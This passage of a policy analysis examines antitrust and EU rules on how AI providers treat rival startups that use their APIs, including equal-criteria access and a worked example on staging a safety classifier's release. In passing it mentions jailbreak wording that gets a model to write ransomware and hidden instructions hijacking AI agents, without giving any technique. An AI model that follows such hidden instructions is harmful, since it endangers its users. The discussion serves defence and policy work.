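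In the earlier worked example, a provider that treated a rival badly lost $800 a month in API profit but gained $1,050 from users who moved to its own application. Because the gain exceeded the loss, the provider sacrificed nothing under the *Novell* approach, and the claim would probably fail. The law would therefore be weakest where a provider has the clearest commercial reason to mistreat a rival. Courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow *Novell*, but a startup that relied on this would be taking a large risk.

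The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have banned the largest online platforms from favouring their own products in ways that harmed competition, while letting them defend measures needed for safety, privacy or security. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, again without success. In March 2026, Brookings considered a new law of this kind unlikely in the current political climate.

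Ramzanali and Rajan see other routes to neutrality. The Federal Trade Commission could write a rule under its existing powers, courts could impose neutrality as an antitrust remedy, or providers could adopt it voluntarily. They expect an FTC rule to face lawsuits and doubt that voluntary promises would work without political pressure. States could also pass their own neutrality laws, as California did with net neutrality in 2018.

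### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. It restricts how gatekeepers use business users' data, bans them from ranking their own products above rivals', and requires them to give outside developers the same operating system features that their own services get. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations.

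A gatekeeper's duties apply only to designated services that fall into one of the law's categories, such as search engines and app stores. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, listed seven gatekeepers, including Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Tech Policy Press reported that the Commission decided against amending the law, so generative AI did not become a new category. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that new AI companies therefore stay outside the law, however large they grow, unless their products fit an existing category.

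The European Commission said it would consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which the Digital Markets Act (DMA) already covers. Its *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, lists gatekeepers' favouring of their own AI services among the Commission's main concerns.

ChatGPT might also qualify as a search engine under the DMA. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it as one under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with risks to users and society. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that designation under the DMA "no longer looks far-fetched", although the test is harder to meet. ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million users in the EU, above the DMA's threshold of 45 million a month. But the DMA normally requires three years of such figures, and the feature only launched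 in late 2024.

Neither designation would necessarily help a startup that builds on OpenAI's API, because the startup needs fair access to the model itself. A rule for search engines covers how ChatGPT finds and ranks websites, and a rule for virtual assistants would mainly protect businesses that reach customers through the assistant. Cloud computing, another category in the DMA, seems closer to what an API provides. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but the investigation did not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's APIs.

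### The AI Act's documentation duty

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build a model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help these companies understand what the model can and can't do. Among other things, it must describe the tasks the model suits, its acceptable-use policy, its input limits, the tools needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

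This duty applies whether or not the customer competes with the provider. Under the EU's code of practice, providers promise to answer a developer's reasonable request for more information, normally within 14 days. A developer that thinks a provider has broken the rules can also complain to the Commission's AI Office.

But the law doesn't entitle the developer to everything the provider's own product team gets. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, but the law sets no minimum notice before a change and lets the provider protect trade secrets. If a new model version started to follow hidden commands more often, a developer could argue that this was a limitation it needed to know about. It might then get a corrected document, but not an early warning or a classifier to stop the attacks.

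### How earlier remedies worked

Equal-treatment rules have often come too late to help the companies that needed them. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, notes that ordinary antitrust enforcement can take a decade to produce remedies (Bruegel, 2026).

| Case | Began | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping, EU | November 2010 | New system for rivals, September 2017 | 6 years 10 months |
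| Amazon's use of seller data, EU | July 2019 | Binding commitments, December 2022 | 3 years 5 months |
| Epic v. Apple, links to outside payment | August 2020 | Order ending Apple's fee on such purchases, April 2025 | 4 years 8 months |
| US government v. Google, search | October 2020 | Order to share data, September 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
| AI assistants on Android, under the DMA | January 2026 | Binding measures, July 2026 | 6 months |

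OpenAI announced its cut-off of Cursor and reversed it within 14 weeks, too soon for any of these procedures to have helped Cursor. The DMA decision was fast partly because the Commission had already designated Android in 2023. Even so, the decision's first benefits will not reach users until summer 2027.

Giving rivals equal terms doesn't always bring them more business. After the Google Shopping decision, Google let competing comparison services bid for places in its shopping box and made its own service bid on the same terms. In November 2019, the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said the change had put more rivals in the box without bringing them much more traffic. Many had already lost most of their visitors. In November 2025, a German court ordered Google to pay the comparison service Idealo about €465 million in damages. The money could compensate Idealo but not restore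 the market to its earlier state.

Other remedies have had clearer effects. The Commission's review of the DMA reports that alternative browsers gained users after phones began offering people a choice of browser, and that more than 40 companies use new ways to move users' data between services. These gains in competition and choice don't show whether phones became more or less secure.

The best-known case in which equal treatment may have weakened security involves Microsoft Windows. In 2009, Microsoft promised the European Commission that other companies' security software could use the same connections to Windows as its own. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from one of these companies, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike's program had access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. Microsoft told *The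 Wall Street Journal* that the 2009 agreement prevented it from closing off Windows as Apple had done with its computers.

CrowdStrike caused the crash by releasing a bad update. Microsoft had promised rivals access only to the interfaces its own security products used, so it could have moved those products out of the kernel and then asked rivals to do the same. An equal-treatment rule is supposed to make it hard for a company to restrict only its competitors, and the agreement did that.

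### The safety case against equal access

The simplest objection to equal treatment is that some customers shouldn't get everything a provider has. GPT-5.6-Cyber answers nearly all requests for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI gives it only to organisations it has checked. If selling the model to CrowdStrike obliged OpenAI to sell it to any company that called itself a security firm, attackers would soon register such companies. A provider's own product can also be safer than direct access to the same model, as with Claude Security.

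Equal access could also make distillation easier. The Vanderbilt draft's security exception was probably meant to cover copiers who use fake accounts, and its foreign-adversary exception would cover some others. An American company that paid its bills and openly trained its own model would be harder to exclude. OpenAI feared something like this when SpaceX bought Cursor, but in December it accepted stricter contract terms instead of a cut-off. Those terms still have to be enforceable, and a provider with no right to cut off a customer would have less power to negotiate them.

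Equal treatment might also slow urgent safety fixes. A provider can test a new safeguard on its own app within hours because it controls the whole product and can reverse the change if something breaks. Customers' products are more varied, and some have no one watching when a request fails. If the law required the provider to release each fix to its customers and its own app at the same time, it might have to delay protecting its own users.

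### Equal criteria instead of equal access

These objections are much weaker against a rule that requires equal criteria. A provider could still refuse a dangerous model to an unvetted company, but it would have to apply the same written conditions to its own products and its rivals' products. A small security startup that passed the same checks as CrowdStrike would get the same model. The provider's own security product would also have to meet these conditions, for example by limiting what users could ask the model to do.

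The 2025 order in the US government's search case against Google requires the company to share certain search data, but only with "qualified competitors", which must meet data-security standards and not endanger national security.

The Commission's Android decision is closer to the AI case. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), rival AI assistants will be able to respond to voice commands and carry out tasks in other apps, as Google's Gemini can. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that Google may require certification for assistants that use five of the most powerful features, including reading data from other apps and operating them on the user's behalf. The certification conditions must be transparent, objective and non-discriminatory, and can include protection against the main risks of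 AI agents. Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users.

Google says the measures still weaken Android's security. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, a blog post that many cybersecurity experts co-signed, it argues that phone makers now help to vet AI assistants and that the decision would give outside apps sensitive permissions without this check. Google has an obvious interest in keeping Gemini ahead, but the risk is plausible, because an assistant that can operate a banking app could do a lot of damage if it followed a hidden instruction.

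Wolters Kluwer makes the opposite criticism, that Google keeps too much control. Google will certify its own competitors or approve the body that does, and it will appoint the body that hears appeals. The Commission cannot easily check conditions such as being "adequately hardened" against attacks. In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose which developers could benefit. It may have changed its approach because an AI agent can do more harm than the headphones and watches at issue in that case.

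Both criticisms can be right, because conditions vague enough to cover new attacks also let Google turn away a competitor, while precise ones go out of date. An independent body could apply flexible conditions with less conflict of interest, but it would need experts who understand the latest attacks, many of whom work for the providers.

### A new classifier that reaches the provider's app first

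Suppose attackers discover wording that makes a model write working ransomware. The provider builds a classifier that catches these requests and could switch it on in its own app today. It needs ten more days to adjust the classifier for the API, where longer requests containing more code cause more false alarms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers get 50 harmful answers a day through the provider's app and 20 through customers' products. The API handles 10 million legitimate requests a day, and the unadjusted classifier would wrongly block 0.5% of them. For simplicity, assume the classifier catches every attack once it is on.

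| Approach | Harmful answers in ten days | Legitimate API requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| App today, API in ten days | 200 | 0 |
| Both in ten days | 700 | 0 |
| Both today | 0 | 500,000 |
| App today, with early use optional for API customers | 80 | 50,000 |

The last row assumes that customers who switch the classifier on early receive 60% of the attacks and 10% of the legitimate traffic on the API. They accept the classifier's false alarms, which other customers avoid.

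If the provider responds to a strict same-day rule by delaying the classifier, attackers get 500 more harmful answers than they would if the app received it first. Releasing the classifier everywhere at once stops the attacks but breaks half a million requests, some of which might come from a hospital or a company trying to fix its own security.

Some attackers would move from the app to the API. If they still obtained 20 of the 50 daily answers there, the total in the first row would rise to 400. The total in the last row could reach 280 if they all found products without the classifier. Both figures are below 700, so the provider shouldn't delay the classifier in the app, but it should move quickly on the API.

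This delay would not be ordinary self-preferencing, because the ransomware's victims may have no connection with the startup, and the startup might even gain customers because its product refuses fewer requests. The provider has a greater conflict of interest with a classifier that protects users, such as one that detects hidden instructions in a downloaded file. If the provider's coding agent has that classifier and a rival's doesn't, the rival's customers face more attacks and have a reason to switch.

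For either kind, an equal-criteria rule could let the provider's app go first under four conditions:

1. The provider uses the same release test for its own product and for similar outside products, such as a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.
2. It starts testing on API traffic at the same time as on its own.
3. It tells API customers what kind of attack the classifier detects and lets them switch it on early.
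4. It records the reason for any delay and sets a date for the next decision.

If rival coding agents passed the test on day three but didn't get the classifier until day 30, the provider would have to explain the delay. The delay would be justified if false alarms had kept the agents from passing until day 30. The Vanderbilt rule could apply to the first case only if a court counted the classifier as a service, and the AI Act's documentation duty wouldn't apply to it.

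An auditor would need the test results and release dates, which outsiders can't see. The auditor would also have to check the test itself, because a provider could set a condition that only its own app can meet, such as several months of history for every user. Staffing matters too, because a provider could start both tests on the same day but assign ten engineers to its own app and one to the API.
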